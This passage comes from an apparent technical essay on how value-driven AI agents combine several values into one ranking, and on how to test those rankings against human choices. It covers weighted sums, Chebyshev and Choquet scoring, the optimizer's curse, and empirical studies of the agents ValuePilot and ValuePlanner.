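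Robert Nozick's *side constraints*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), are harder to represent. They forbid an agent to violate someone's rights, even to prevent more violations by others. A large penalty in the sum doesn't have this effect. If each lie subtracts 1,000 points, the agent will tell one lie to prevent two by others. Defenders of an all-inclusive sum can reply that the penalty should apply only to the lie the agent would be telling now. The sum then gives the answer Nozick wanted, but the leaf holding the penalty is little more than the rule written as a number.

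A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty for lying. If the penalty is infinite, every action with even a tiny chance of involving a lie scores minus infinity, and the agent can't rank those actions against each other. A rule outside the sum also has to handle uncertainty, because it needs a threshold for how likely a violation must be before it forbids an action. Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when only a violation would prevent a catastrophe.

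The case for keeping a reason outside the sum is clearest when the reason is a doubt about the sum itself. Ann's refusal and the quantilizer both respond to the chance that a judgment is badly wrong. If the designer added a leaf for "the scores may be wrong", they would have to score each action on it, trusting the same judgment that is in doubt.

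## Where a weighted sum ranks actions wrongly

Adding weighted scores assumes that a point on one value is always worth the same number of points on another, however severe the loss and whatever else the action does. This assumption causes some wrong rankings. Even when it holds, the ranking can be wrong because the designer scaled or estimated the scores badly.

### Large gains that buy grave losses

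The care robot has to order its user's heart medicine. A pharmacy sells it at the normal price, and a website that sometimes sends fakes charges €100 less. Health has a weight of 0.9, wealth has 0.1, and each euro saved is one point of wealth. If the pharmacy scores 0 on both values and the website scores −10 on health and +100 on wealth, the website's total is

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 100 = +1.

The robot orders from the website, although health has nine times the weight of wealth. With these weights, a point of health is worth €9. The user may have agreed to that price for a slightly healthier dinner, but the sum also applies it to risking his life for €100, which nobody asked him about.

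Compensation is often what he wants. Without it, the robot would spend all his money on tiny improvements to his diet. The mistake is using the same rate for small and serious losses, and the designer can correct it and still use a weighted sum. If she makes the health score fall faster for serious harm, so that a likely fake scores −40, the website's total drops to −26. But she has to find out how much worse serious harm is, and a saving of more than €360 would still put the website first.

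She can also cap the score for wealth. If no saving earns more than 20 points, wealth can add at most 2 to a total, and the website scores −7 however cheap it is. But the robot then no longer distinguishes between saving €30 and saving €3,000. A veto on health would also stop the order, but it would forbid trade-offs that the user might accept.

Which repair suits the user depends on how he ranks the two values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two relations distinguished by the philosopher James Griffin. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. *Discontinuity* is weaker: enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. A sum with a ceiling can represent discontinuity, since any health benefit that adds more than 2 to the total outranks any amount of money. It can't represent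 trumping as long as small health benefits earn small scores, because a benefit that adds 1 would still lose to a large saving. If health trumps wealth for the user, he needs a priority order.

### Balanced options that no weights select

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner who can send her equipment to one of three sites. One has only the first of two minerals, another has only the second, and the third has some of both but less in total. She prefers the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests.

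In an invented example, three sites contain these amounts of two minerals: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). If the first mineral has a weight of *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, the totals are *w* for A, 1 − *w* for B and 0.4 for C. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so C never ranks first. Yet C is Pareto-optimal, because A and B each lack one of the minerals.

A graph with one mineral on each axis shows why. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and maximizing the sum means sliding that line outwards to the last option it touches. Changing the weights only tilts the line. C lies in a dent behind the straight line between A and B, so the sliding line always reaches C before at least one of A and B. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometrical argument for the general result that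 varying the weights reaches every part of the Pareto-optimal set only if the set forms a convex curve, with no dents.

Roijers and colleagues call the options that win for at least one set of weights the *convex hull*, and all the Pareto-optimal options the *Pareto front*. C is on the front but not on the hull. If it had 0.6 of each mineral, it would win whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6. With 0.5 of each, it would tie at equal weights and lose at any others.

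A designer can miss options like C even if she tests every possible value of *w*, because C never ranks first. If an owner chooses C, no weights can explain her choice, so a program that infers weights from her behaviour will still predict A or B.

One reply is that C should lose. If the owner tosses a fair coin between A and B, she gets 0.5 of each mineral on average, which beats C on both. Roijers and colleagues show that, for any option in a dent, an agent that may randomize can mix options from the convex hull to get an average at least as good on every value.

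An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can alternate between actions instead of tossing a coin. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from D. J. White, three actions yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two values, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. Always taking the third action gives 1/(1 − γ) on each value, while alternating between the other two, starting with the first, gives 3/(1 − γ²) on the first value and 3γ/(1 − γ²) on the second. With γ = 0.9, alternating gives 15.8 and 14.2, and the third action gives 10 on each. If γ is below 0.5, alternating gives less than the third action on the second value, because rewards on that value start a step later and are discounted too heavily. With γ = 0.4, alternating gives 3.6 and 1.4, and the third action gives 1.7 on each.

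The reply fails if the owner cares about each outcome instead of the average. Suppose she can choose only once and needs some of both minerals to keep both clients. If she chooses C, the smaller of her two amounts is 0.4. The coin toss gives her 0.5 of each mineral on average, but whichever way it lands, she has 0 of one mineral and nothing for that client. Randomizing can also be unacceptable in itself. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing a patient's treatment, which shouldn't be decided by a coin toss.

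### Maximin and Chebyshev scoring

If the reply fails, the designer needs a formula that can select C. *Maximin* rates each action by its lowest score on any value and picks the action with the highest rating. A and B are rated 0 and C is rated 0.4, so maximin picks C. But maximin ignores an action's other scores, so an option D = (0.4, 1) would only tie with C, although it has the same amount of one mineral and more of the other.

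*Chebyshev scoring* measures how far an action falls short of an ideal. The designer picks a reference point *p* with a very good score on each value, and the program calculates

S(a) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − vᵢ(a)| − ε × Σᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − vᵢ(a)|.

The first part is the largest weighted shortfall, which mostly determines the ranking. The second part adds a tiny fraction ε of all the shortfalls to break ties. In the table, both weights are 0.5, the reference point is (1, 1) and ε is 0.01.

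| Option | Weighted sum | Maximin | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | **0.5** | 0 | −0.505 |
| B = (0, 1) | **0.5** | 0 | −0.505 |
| C = (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | **0.4** | **−0.306** |
| D = (0.4, 1), if available | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.303 |

The bold figures mark the winners among A, B and C. If D is available, Chebyshev scoring puts it just ahead of C. The formula can also rank an unbalanced option first, as it does with A when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Roijers and colleagues report that every Pareto-optimal option wins for some set of Chebyshev weights.

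The weights mean something different in the Chebyshev formula, however. In a sum, a weight of 0.9 against 0.1 means that one unit of the first mineral is worth nine of the second, while in the Chebyshev formula it means that a shortfall on the first mineral counts nine times as much when the program looks for the worst shortfall. A designer therefore can't reuse weights from swing weighting without asking new questions. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) likewise treats the choice of formula as affecting both how to interpret the preference parameters and which compromise wins.

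These formulas also make it harder to score a plan step by step. For example, with an ideal reference point of (3, 3), a plan might have one step that yields (0, 3) and another that yields (3, 0). Together the steps reach the ideal, so the plan has a shortfall of 0. But with equal weights each step scores −1.515 on its own, so a planner that adds up the step scores would give the plan −3.03 and reject it.

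The best next action can depend on what the agent has already achieved. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent wants the smaller of two totals to be as large as possible, and it can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), adding (4, 4) is better, because the smaller total becomes 7 rather than 3. If it has (5, 0), adding (0, 5) is better, because the smaller total becomes 5 rather than 4. The agent therefore has to track its gains so far, as Cranefield and colleagues' care robot does with its value states.

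### Values that interact

A goal's worth can depend on the rest of the plan. In the philosopher John Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition*, someone wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend will give it to him only if he eats a dill pickle first. If the ice cream is worth 8 and the pickle −1, the sum is 7, which is more than an apple worth 5. But the ice cream tastes much worse after the pickle. If the two together are worth only 2, he should take the apple.

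Pollock calls two things *value-theoretically independent* if the value of having both equals the sum of their separate values. He proposes that an agent add values by default and store exceptions for when things aren't independent. For example, the agent stores a value of 2 for "ice cream after a pickle" and uses it instead of the sum whenever a plan includes both.

If two stored combinations overlap, the program subtracts the value of the shared part to avoid counting it twice. Suppose the agent has also stored a value of 4 for a pickle with beer. Unless it has an entry for all three together, it values them at 2 + 4 − (−1) = 7, because both combinations already include the pickle's value of −1.

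This approach needs few numbers if exceptions are rare. Pollock estimates that an agent that cares about 150 simple features of the world needs about 300 numbers if most of the features are independent. Ranking every combination would take at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. But someone has to notice each exception, because the program will add up the values of any combination that nobody has listed.

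Some values matter mainly in combination. A patient's autonomy requires both that he understands his options and that he is free to choose between them. The care robot could read him every detail about two treatments and then book the one his doctor prefers (10 for information, 2 for freedom), or give him a short summary and let him decide (5 for each). With weights of 0.5 each, booking the treatment for him scores 6 and letting him decide scores 5. Booking ranks higher because the sum counts the information in full, even though he can hardly use it.

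A *multiplicative form* adds a term for the combination. With the scores *i* for information and *f* for freedom rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the designer could use

U = 0.1*i* + 0.1*f* + 0.8*if*.

Booking for him then scores 0.28 and letting him decide scores 0.30. A negative last term would suit values that can replace each other, such as a visit and a phone call from the same friend. The designer should keep the scores at or above zero, because otherwise the product of two negative scores would count two harms as a benefit. Keeney and Raiffa's general multiplicative form needs only one more number than a weighted sum, but it assumes that all the values interact in the same way, so it can't treat some pairs as complements and others as substitutes.

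The *Choquet integral*, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, is more flexible. The designer gives a weight to every set of values instead of every value. For the patient, she might give 0.2 to information alone, 0.2 to freedom alone and 1 to the two together. The program then works upwards from the lowest score:

1. When the robot books the treatment for him, both values reach 2. These 2 points count with the weight of the full set, 1, and add 2.
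2. Only information rises from 2 to 10. These 8 points count with the weight of information alone, 0.2, and add 1.6.
3. The total is 3.6.

Letting him decide scores 5 on both values, so it totals 5 and wins. In general, if the scores in ascending order are x₁ to xₙ and x₀ is 0, the total is

Σₖ (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) × μ(Aₖ),

where Aₖ is the set of values that score at least xₖ, and μ(Aₖ) is that set's weight.

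The same method can correct for overlapping leaves, such as the three that make tidying outscore a hobby in ValuePlanner. If the designer gives those three leaves a total weight of 0.5 and gives achievement the other 0.5, tidying gets 2 because it scores 4 on each of the three, and the hobby gets 5 because it scores 10 on achievement.

The number of questions grows quickly, though. Four leaves have only 14 sets to weight, but 33 leaves have more than eight billion. Allowing only pairs to interact reduces this to about 560, which is still too many to ask a user. Merging the leaves that interact is often easier. The designer could replace information and freedom with one leaf for informed choice, score that leaf as a whole and keep the sum for everything else.

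### When a rejected option changes the winner

A traveller is choosing between two hotels and gives quiet a weight of 0.6 and comfort 0.4. Hotel A scores 10 for quiet and 5 for comfort, and hotel B scores 5 and 8. The booking program rescales each value so that the worst hotel on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Hotel C is then added, with scores of −10 and 6. It is worse than B on both values, so nobody should choose it, but adding it to the list moves B into first place.

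| Hotel | Quiet, comfort | Total with A and B listed | Total with C added | Total with fixed scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5 | **0.60** | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| B | 5, 8 | 0.40 | **0.85** | 0.81 |
| C | −10, 6 | – | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Adding C widens the range for quiet from 5 points to 20. A's advantage of 5 points therefore shrinks from the whole scale to a quarter of it, while B's advantage in comfort still covers the whole scale. The same neglect of range distorted the choice of car in Monat's example, but here adding a hotel to the list triggers it. This also makes the ranking easy to manipulate, because a website that earns more commission from B can favour B just by adding a noisy hotel.

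Fixed scales, which Monat proposed for his cars, also solve this problem. In the last column, both scales run from −10 to 10, and A beats B by 0.09 whatever else is on the list. The designer should let a hotel outside this range score below 0 or above 1. She should also fix the reference point in Chebyshev scoring in advance, because a point set from the best scores on the list will move when the list changes.

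A new option can be a good reason to change one's mind if it carries information. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon instead of steak. When he learns that the menu also has frogs' legs and snails, he switches to steak because he now thinks the kitchen can cook one properly. A designer can represent this by raising the steak's effect score without changing the scales or weights.

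### Values without a common measure

A total also forces a verdict on every pair of actions, because one number must be greater than, less than or equal to another. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses choices that seem to fit none of these, such as a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Her *small-improvement argument* starts with two options, neither of which seems better than the other. *Parity of Value* (2007), a philosophy blog post, sets out the steps with artists and their creative genius:

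1. Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo.
2. Mozart+, an imaginary Mozart who was slightly more creative, is better than Mozart.
3. Mozart+ is not better than Michelangelo.
4. If Mozart and Michelangelo were equal, Mozart+ would have to be better than Michelangelo. So they are not equal either.

Suppose a weighted sum gives the two careers 7 points each. If the accounting firm then raises its offer by €100 a year, accounting rises to 7.01 and ranks first. But someone torn between the two would hardly consider €100 decisive, so it seems wrong to describe the careers as tied at 7.

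Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are still comparable, because each is clearly better than a very bad artist and a chain of small improvements could turn that artist into a great one. She says the two are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, because it may be indeterminate which artist is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is tall. In a later paper, Chang agrees that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness, and says this is why she argued separately against that explanation. The dispute matters less for the design of an agent than for the theory of value, since either explanation is a reason not to let €100 settle the choice.

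A designer might replace each total with an interval and treat overlapping intervals as undecided. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that intervals can't represent parity. In practice, comparing intervals can also miss a clear improvement. Suppose accounting scores 9 for security and 3 for excitement, skydiving scores 3 and 9, and any weight for security from 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable. Both careers have totals between 5.4 and 6.6. If the raise adds 0.1 to accounting's security score, its interval becomes 5.44 to 6.66. This overlaps with the old interval, so the comparison doesn't rank the same job with more money above the job without it.

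The agent can avoid this by comparing the options at each reasonable set of weights and ranking one career above another only if its total is higher at all of them. Accounting with the raise then beats accounting without it. But skydiving beats both versions if security has a weight of 0.4 and loses to both if the weight is 0.6, so the agent leaves that comparison open. This reproduces the pattern in Chang's argument using only weighted sums.

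However, the agent may then be left with several candidates it can't rank, and it needs a rule for switching between them. If it accepts any swap that isn't clearly worse, it could exchange accounting with the raise for skydiving, then skydiving for accounting without the raise, and so lose €100 a year. It can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up.

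Some agents don't use weights. Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019), in a paper with the same title as van der Weide and colleagues' *Practical Reasoning Using Values*, describe a policy-maker who wants farmers to make better use of water. The policy-maker's values are economic development, environmental protection and workers' well-being. Subsidizing fertilizer promotes economic development and well-being, modern irrigation promotes economic development, and controls on fertilizer protect the environment. The agent orders the values in a hierarchy, which can leave some pairs unranked, and uses it to resolve conflicts between values that have no common measure.

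The agent uses argumentation to decide both what is true and what to do. For example, monthly inspections of farms in a dry zone are a reason to think that someone supervises fertilizer use, and low spending on farmers' training is a reason to doubt it. A policy-maker can see which reason decided the question more easily than they could from a total.

But some weighing remains. Teze and colleagues combine several indicators, including housing, transport and education, into a yes-or-no index for each value, such as whether salaries are high enough. They acknowledge that these indicators may stand for other values, so someone still has to decide how much housing must improve to make up for worse transport. Like Battaglino and colleagues' violation conditions, a yes-or-no index also doesn't distinguish small harms from large ones.

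Defenders of summing can reply that anyone who makes trade-offs consistently already has a rate of exchange between values. Roijers and colleagues start from the similar premise that whenever someone picks one option, they have in effect reduced its several values to a single measure, even if only in their head. A town might give up €50,000 of farm income to keep one stretch of river clean, then refuse to give up €20,000 for an equally valuable stretch. By reversing the two decisions, it could have had just as much clean river and €30,000 more. To avoid such waste, the town has to put a price on clean water, at least implicitly.

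This is a good argument against refusing to compare values at all, but it doesn't justify using a weighted sum. The town's price could reasonably rise as clean rivers become scarcer, whereas constant weights keep it fixed. The mine owner who chooses C is also consistent, even though no weighted sum describes her choice. Someone who puts one value strictly before another never trades the first for the second, so there is no exchange rate between them.

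People may also find it hard to state a rate that their choices imply. If a new railway line would spoil a beautiful view, economists could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices, but Roijers and colleagues point out that people often find hypothetical trade-offs much harder than choosing between real alternatives. The designer can therefore remove only the options that no acceptable formula would choose and show the user the rest. By the definitions in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), she needs to keep only the convex hull if she knows that the user's preferences follow a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights. If she knows only that he prefers more of each value to less, she has to keep the whole Pareto front, including options like C.

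### Why the top-ranked action tends to disappoint

Errors in the scores tend to make the top-ranked action look better than it is, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose two meals are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The higher estimate is 12 in three of the four equally likely combinations and 8 in the fourth, so it averages 11, which is 1 point too high. With ten meals, the highest estimate is 12 in all but one of 1,024 combinations.

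An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate is more likely to pick one it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction, quotes a calculation for equally good options whose estimates have normally distributed errors. On average, the chosen option's true value is 0.85 standard deviations of the error below its estimate when there are three options, and about two standard deviations below when there are 30.

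The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. The original paper understated the effect in those cases because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options. The table gives the gap and the disappointment in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between the true values | Average disappointment, as first printed | Corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
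|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is therefore worst when an agent gives rough scores to many similar actions, as a language model might when it rates 50 ways to spend an evening. If all the errors have the same spread, the ranking is still the best guess available, and only the winner's total is misleading. That matters if the agent compares the total with a threshold, for instance to decide whether to act without asking.

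The ranking can also be wrong if some scores are less reliable than others. A reader of the online introduction illustrated this with ten boxes of coins, each labeled with the number of coins inside plus an error. The first box is labeled 50, and its error is zero. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of their errors is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins, so the first box has the most.

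Smith and Winkler's repair is to combine each estimate with what the agent already believed about options of that kind, using Bayes' rule. If the true values and the errors are roughly normal, the adjusted estimate is

m + s²/(s² + e²) × (estimate − m),

where *m* is the average value of such options, s² is the variance of their true values, and e² is the variance of the error. The less reliable the estimate, the closer it moves to the average.

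For the nine uncertain boxes, the average is 48.6 and the variance of the printed numbers is 71.5. The dice alone account for a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between boxes. The fraction is 5/71.5 = 0.07, so the box marked 60 has an adjusted value of 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4, and the box marked 50 wins narrowly.

The correction is only as good as these assumptions. Nine numbers are a weak basis for estimating the real differences, and if the agent assumed a variance of 20 instead of 5, the adjusted value would be 51.2 and the agent would pick the wrong box. Several readers of the introduction objected that it isn't obvious what the agent should believe beforehand. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as predicting how well the winner will do or minimizing the loss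 from choosing the wrong option.

A designer who can't estimate the errors can have someone score the leading actions again without seeing the first scores. If the new scorer doesn't share the old one's biases, the second estimate of the winner is free of the curse, because the agent didn't use it to select the winner. This takes extra work, but only for a few actions.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

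The same symptom can have more than one cause, so it is worth recalculating a suspicious case by hand before changing the formula.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large gain on a minor value outweighs a grave loss | The sum uses the same rate for small and extreme effects | Steeper scores for grave harm, a ceiling on minor values, or a veto | More questions for the user; gains above the ceiling count for nothing |
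| The winner leaves one essential value with almost nothing | High scores elsewhere make up for the lowest one | Maximin scoring | Only the lowest score counts |
| A balanced, Pareto-optimal action loses under all weights | It lies in a dent between more extreme actions | Chebyshev scoring | Weights are no longer rates of exchange; the agent has to score whole plans |
| A combination scores much more or less than it is worth | The values interact | A stored value for the combination, a merged leaf, a multiplicative form or the Choquet integral | More numbers to set |
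| Adding an option that nobody would choose changes the winner | The scales stretch to fit the list | Fixed scale ends | The designer has to choose the ends in advance |
| A trivial improvement settles a hard choice | The sum treats undecided options as exactly equal | A range of weights, or a partial order of values | Several candidates may remain |
| Chosen actions keep turning out worse than their totals | The agent tends to select overestimated actions | Bayesian adjustment, or fresh scores for the leaders | Assumptions about the errors, or extra scoring |

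## Testing the scheme against what people choose

A designer needs data from people to check whether the numbers in the scheme are right, because recalculating a case by hand can expose a faulty formula but not a wrong number. She can test four parts of the scheme separately. She can test activation by describing situations to people and asking which values matter in each. She can test effect scores by asking how far one action helps or harms one value, without asking anyone to choose. She can test the weights by giving the user a new trade-off question and checking whether his weights predict his answer. Finally, she can test the ranking by comparing the program's order of the actions with the user's own.

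A good match on the ranking doesn't show that the other three parts are right, because errors can cancel out. On the wet morning, the woman's appearance has an effective weight of 0.20, and the three journeys score −8, +3 and +8 on it. A program that halves these scores and doubles the weight gets the same totals, so the bus still ranks first. If the designer then asks the woman about her weights and corrects 0.40 to 0.20, the scores will still be too small. Cycling will then get 1.0, the bus 0.6 and the taxi −0.4, so the program will wrongly rank cycling first.

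Some choices also reveal little about the weights behind them. The Roadworld program predicted drivers' routes well even where it had learned the wrong weight for sustainability.

### Dividing money

*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) compares simulated agents with people playing the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money and leaves the rest to a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets their share; otherwise both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people sometimes reject offers as high as 40% of the sum.

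The human data came from five earlier experiments with 5,950 demands and replies, which Mercuur and colleagues put on a scale where the sum is 1,000. They built three kinds of agent:

- The economic learner cares only about money. It tries out different demands (or, as a responder, different limits on what it will accept) and favours those that have earned it the most so far.
- The value agent weighs wealth against fairness. Its wealth score rises with the money it gets, and its fairness score peaks at an equal split.
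- The norm agent does what it thinks others expect. As a responder, it accepts demands up to the average of those it has seen. As a proposer, it demands the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted.

They also mixed value agents and norm agents in one population.

A weighted sum of the wealth and fairness scores was tried for the value agent and dropped. With that formula, a proposer dividing 1,000 demands either exactly half or everything, whereas people's demands spread out gradually around 562. Above 500, each extra unit of money lowers the fairness score by twice as much as it raises the wealth score, so the proposer stops at 500 unless wealth has more than twice the weight of fairness.

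The formula they kept is

u = −w₁/(s₁ + d) − w₂/(s₂ + d),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of wealth and fairness, s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and *d* is a constant. A value that gets almost nothing now counts heavily against a demand, so many agents settle on a compromise. This is still a weighted sum, but of the curved scores −1/(s + d) instead of the original ones. The failure of the first formula is therefore evidence against scoring wealth and fairness in straight lines, not against adding.

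In the one-round game, Mercuur and colleagues let the agents practise until their behaviour settled, then compared that behaviour with what people do in their first round.

| Players | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 (95% interval 547–576) | 129 | 81% (95% interval 76–85%) |
| Economic learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
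| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

The value agents fit the human data best, but Mercuur and colleagues had tuned them to that data. They tried about 80,000 combinations of two numbers, the average and the spread of the agents' preference for wealth over fairness, and kept the one that came closest to the human demand and acceptance rate. With two adjustable numbers and two targets, a close match isn't surprising. The spread of demands, which they didn't fit, is a fairer test, and the agents' demands varied somewhat less than people's. The fitted numbers also look odd, because the printed formulas give about one agent in ten a negative weight for wealth, so that more money lowers its utility, unless the program cuts off the extremes.

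Neither the economic learners nor the norm agents matched both the average human demand and the average human acceptance rate in any setting tested. Norm agents could match the demand from some starting points, but their acceptance rate always settled near 50% or 100%.

Mercuur and colleagues then looked at rounds 2 to 10, starting the learners and norm agents from people's first-round behaviour. People's demands rose slightly over the rounds, while their acceptance rate dipped and then recovered. Value agents can't reproduce this because their values never change. Norm agents made demands much like people's, but accepted only about half of the demands they received in the second round, because each responder had taken the first demand it saw as its limit. Mixed populations with a limited number of norm agents, such as 10 out of 32, came closest to people's behaviour. Most of their averages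 fell within the 95% intervals for people, but no mixture matched people throughout, and the late recovery in acceptance was missing.

A 95% interval shows how precisely the data estimate the human average. If the agents' average is outside it, the model is probably wrong about something, but an average inside it only means that the data don't show a difference between the two. A population in which half the proposers demanded 400 and half demanded 724 would average 562 and pass, though it would look nothing like the people in the experiments. A smaller human sample would also widen the interval and make the test easier to pass.

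Mercuur and colleagues therefore use the test to identify which models can reproduce human behaviour. They suggest measuring how values are distributed among real people and interviewing players about their reasons. These measurements would replace the two fitted numbers, so a match with human behaviour would also be evidence about the weights.

### ValuePilot and 40 people

Luo and colleagues separately tested two parts of ValuePilot, their household system. For value recognition, they kept about a sixth of their scenarios for testing. In this test, 66.7% of the scores were within 0.2 of GPT-4's labels, and 40.0% were within 0.05.

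Forty people took part in the ranking test. They rated the importance of six values from 0 to 1, practised on three questions and revised their ratings. Each person then ranked four to six possible actions in each of 11 everyday situations. In one, a student has just poured the last of the orange juice on a hot day and notices a roommate watching. The student could share it, give it away, play rock-paper-scissors for it or drink it all.

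ValuePilot had to predict each person's rankings from the ratings. Seven language models got the same ratings, definitions of the values and the answers of two real participants as examples.

Luo and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the top action in the two lists, then the top two, the top three and so on, and averaging the share of actions the lists have in common at each step. If a person ranks four actions A, B, C, D and the program ranks them B, A, C, D, the shares are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 75%. Even random orders would average about 60% on these 11 questions and get the first choice right 21% of the time.

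| Method | Similarity to people's rankings | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 60% | 21% |
| GPT-5, the best language model tested | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| ValuePilot without the situation multiplier | 70.0% | 43.6% |
| ValuePilot without people's ratings | 61.1% | 31.8% |

On a scale from random to perfect rankings, ValuePilot scores about a third of the way up and GPT-5 about a fifth. ValuePilot still gets people's first choice wrong more often than right. Newer language models might do better than GPT-5.

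The last row uses equal weights for comparison. These rankings are barely more similar to people's than random ones, although Dawes found that equal weights often predict well. People's own priorities therefore seem to explain most of the match. The situation multiplier helps less clearly with first choices, where it adds 2.5 points, well within the reported margin of error of about 4 points.

The ranking method also mattered. The analytic hierarchy process scored 72.9%, about the same as ValuePilot's pairwise comparisons, while multi-attribute utility theory scored 67.1%.

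The true match may be lower than 73.2%. Luo and colleagues set the number used to mix effect scores with preferences to 0.3 because that value agreed best with human choices. If those choices came from the same 40 people, ValuePilot had an advantage over the language models. The sample is also narrow, since more than half of the participants were students, and 11 situations are too few to show how the system would handle, for example, a large purchase or a sick parent.

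The self-rated weights are another weakness. People rated the importance of each value directly, a method Fischer found insensitive to the range of the options, and one person's 0.8 for safety may not mean the same as another's. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better psychometric methods might capture relative importance more accurately.

The instructions probably raised the agreement too. For each situation, people first ticked the values that each action served, then ranked the actions after being told to let their ratings guide them. In effect, they worked through a small value tree before they chose, which people seldom do for small everyday choices. A stricter test would collect the choices first and ask for the ratings a week later. The ticks would still be a useful check on the network's effect scores, since they come from people and don't depend on the ranking.

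### ValuePlanner's larger gains

ValuePlanner receives a set of weights and decides how to spend its time in a simulated home. It is not tested on predicting human choices. *Bridging Values and Behavior* compares it with four other agents based on language models in ten scenarios. The scenarios use five sets of weights, each once with the agent rested and fed and once with it exhausted and hungry.

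Both main measures used GPT-5 as a judge. For value gain, it scored each step on the seven values, and a program calculated the weighted total. For preference alignment, it estimated the order of the agent's values from the agent's behaviour alone. The alignment score is 1 if the estimated order matches the assigned order and −1 if it is the exact reverse, and the top values count more towards the score.

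| Agent | Value gain | Preference alignment | Different kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner gained far more value than the others, but its behaviour didn't reveal its assigned weights more clearly. ReAct, which plans one step at a time, gained the least value but had the highest alignment.

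The last column divides each agent's gain by its number of different kinds of action, and the result is between 1.0 and 1.2 for all five. This suggests that ValuePlanner gained more by taking more kinds of action, not by picking actions that suited its weights better. The formula rewards this because it has no penalty for time.

Most of ValuePlanner's lead comes from its critic, the language model that reviews a plan before the agent carries it out. With no rounds of criticism, the gain was 12.42, close to that of the other agents. It rose to 14.61 with two rounds and 17.08 with four. The critic's instructions are to look for valuable opportunities that the plan has missed, which tends to lengthen plans. They also include the value definitions that GPT-5 used for scoring, so the critic steers plans towards what GPT-5 scores highly.

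ValuePlanner also has an adjustment step: after each completed or failed subgoal, a language model revises the rest of the plan. Removing this step raised the gain from 17.08 to 18.30, but the share of subgoals that failed also rose, from 3.0% to 5.1%. *Bridging Values and Behavior* argues that adjustment makes plans more coherent and reduces walking back and forth, which the gain doesn't fully reflect. If so, value gain is an incomplete measure of a good plan. The difference in gain could also be chance, because the reported spread around each average is more than 7 points.

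Two studies with people checked GPT-5's scoring and the agent's behaviour. In one, 13 participants compared pairs of action sequences by different agents and said which served each value better and which was better overall. Their answers correlated strongly with GPT-5's scores. This supports using the scores to tell which of two plans is better, but it doesn't show that people would see a rise from 11.91 to 17.08 as a 43% improvement.

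In the other study, people watched 16 of ValuePlanner's action sequences and guessed the order of its values. Their 48 guesses were clearly better than random orders, so the weights visibly affect what the agent does. But the study didn't include the other four agents, so it doesn't show whether ValuePlanner's extra planning makes its values easier to recognize.

### Telling a language model what to value

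A designer could skip the formula and tell a language model which values to act on. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) asked seven models to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of Schwartz's ten values, such as power. The models then filled in the questionnaires that psychologists give to people, answering more than five million questions in all.

The answers formed the same circle of compatible and opposing values as people's answers do, with similarity scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Yehudai and colleagues got the best match when they used a model with no assigned value to represent the 53% of people who have no single dominant value.

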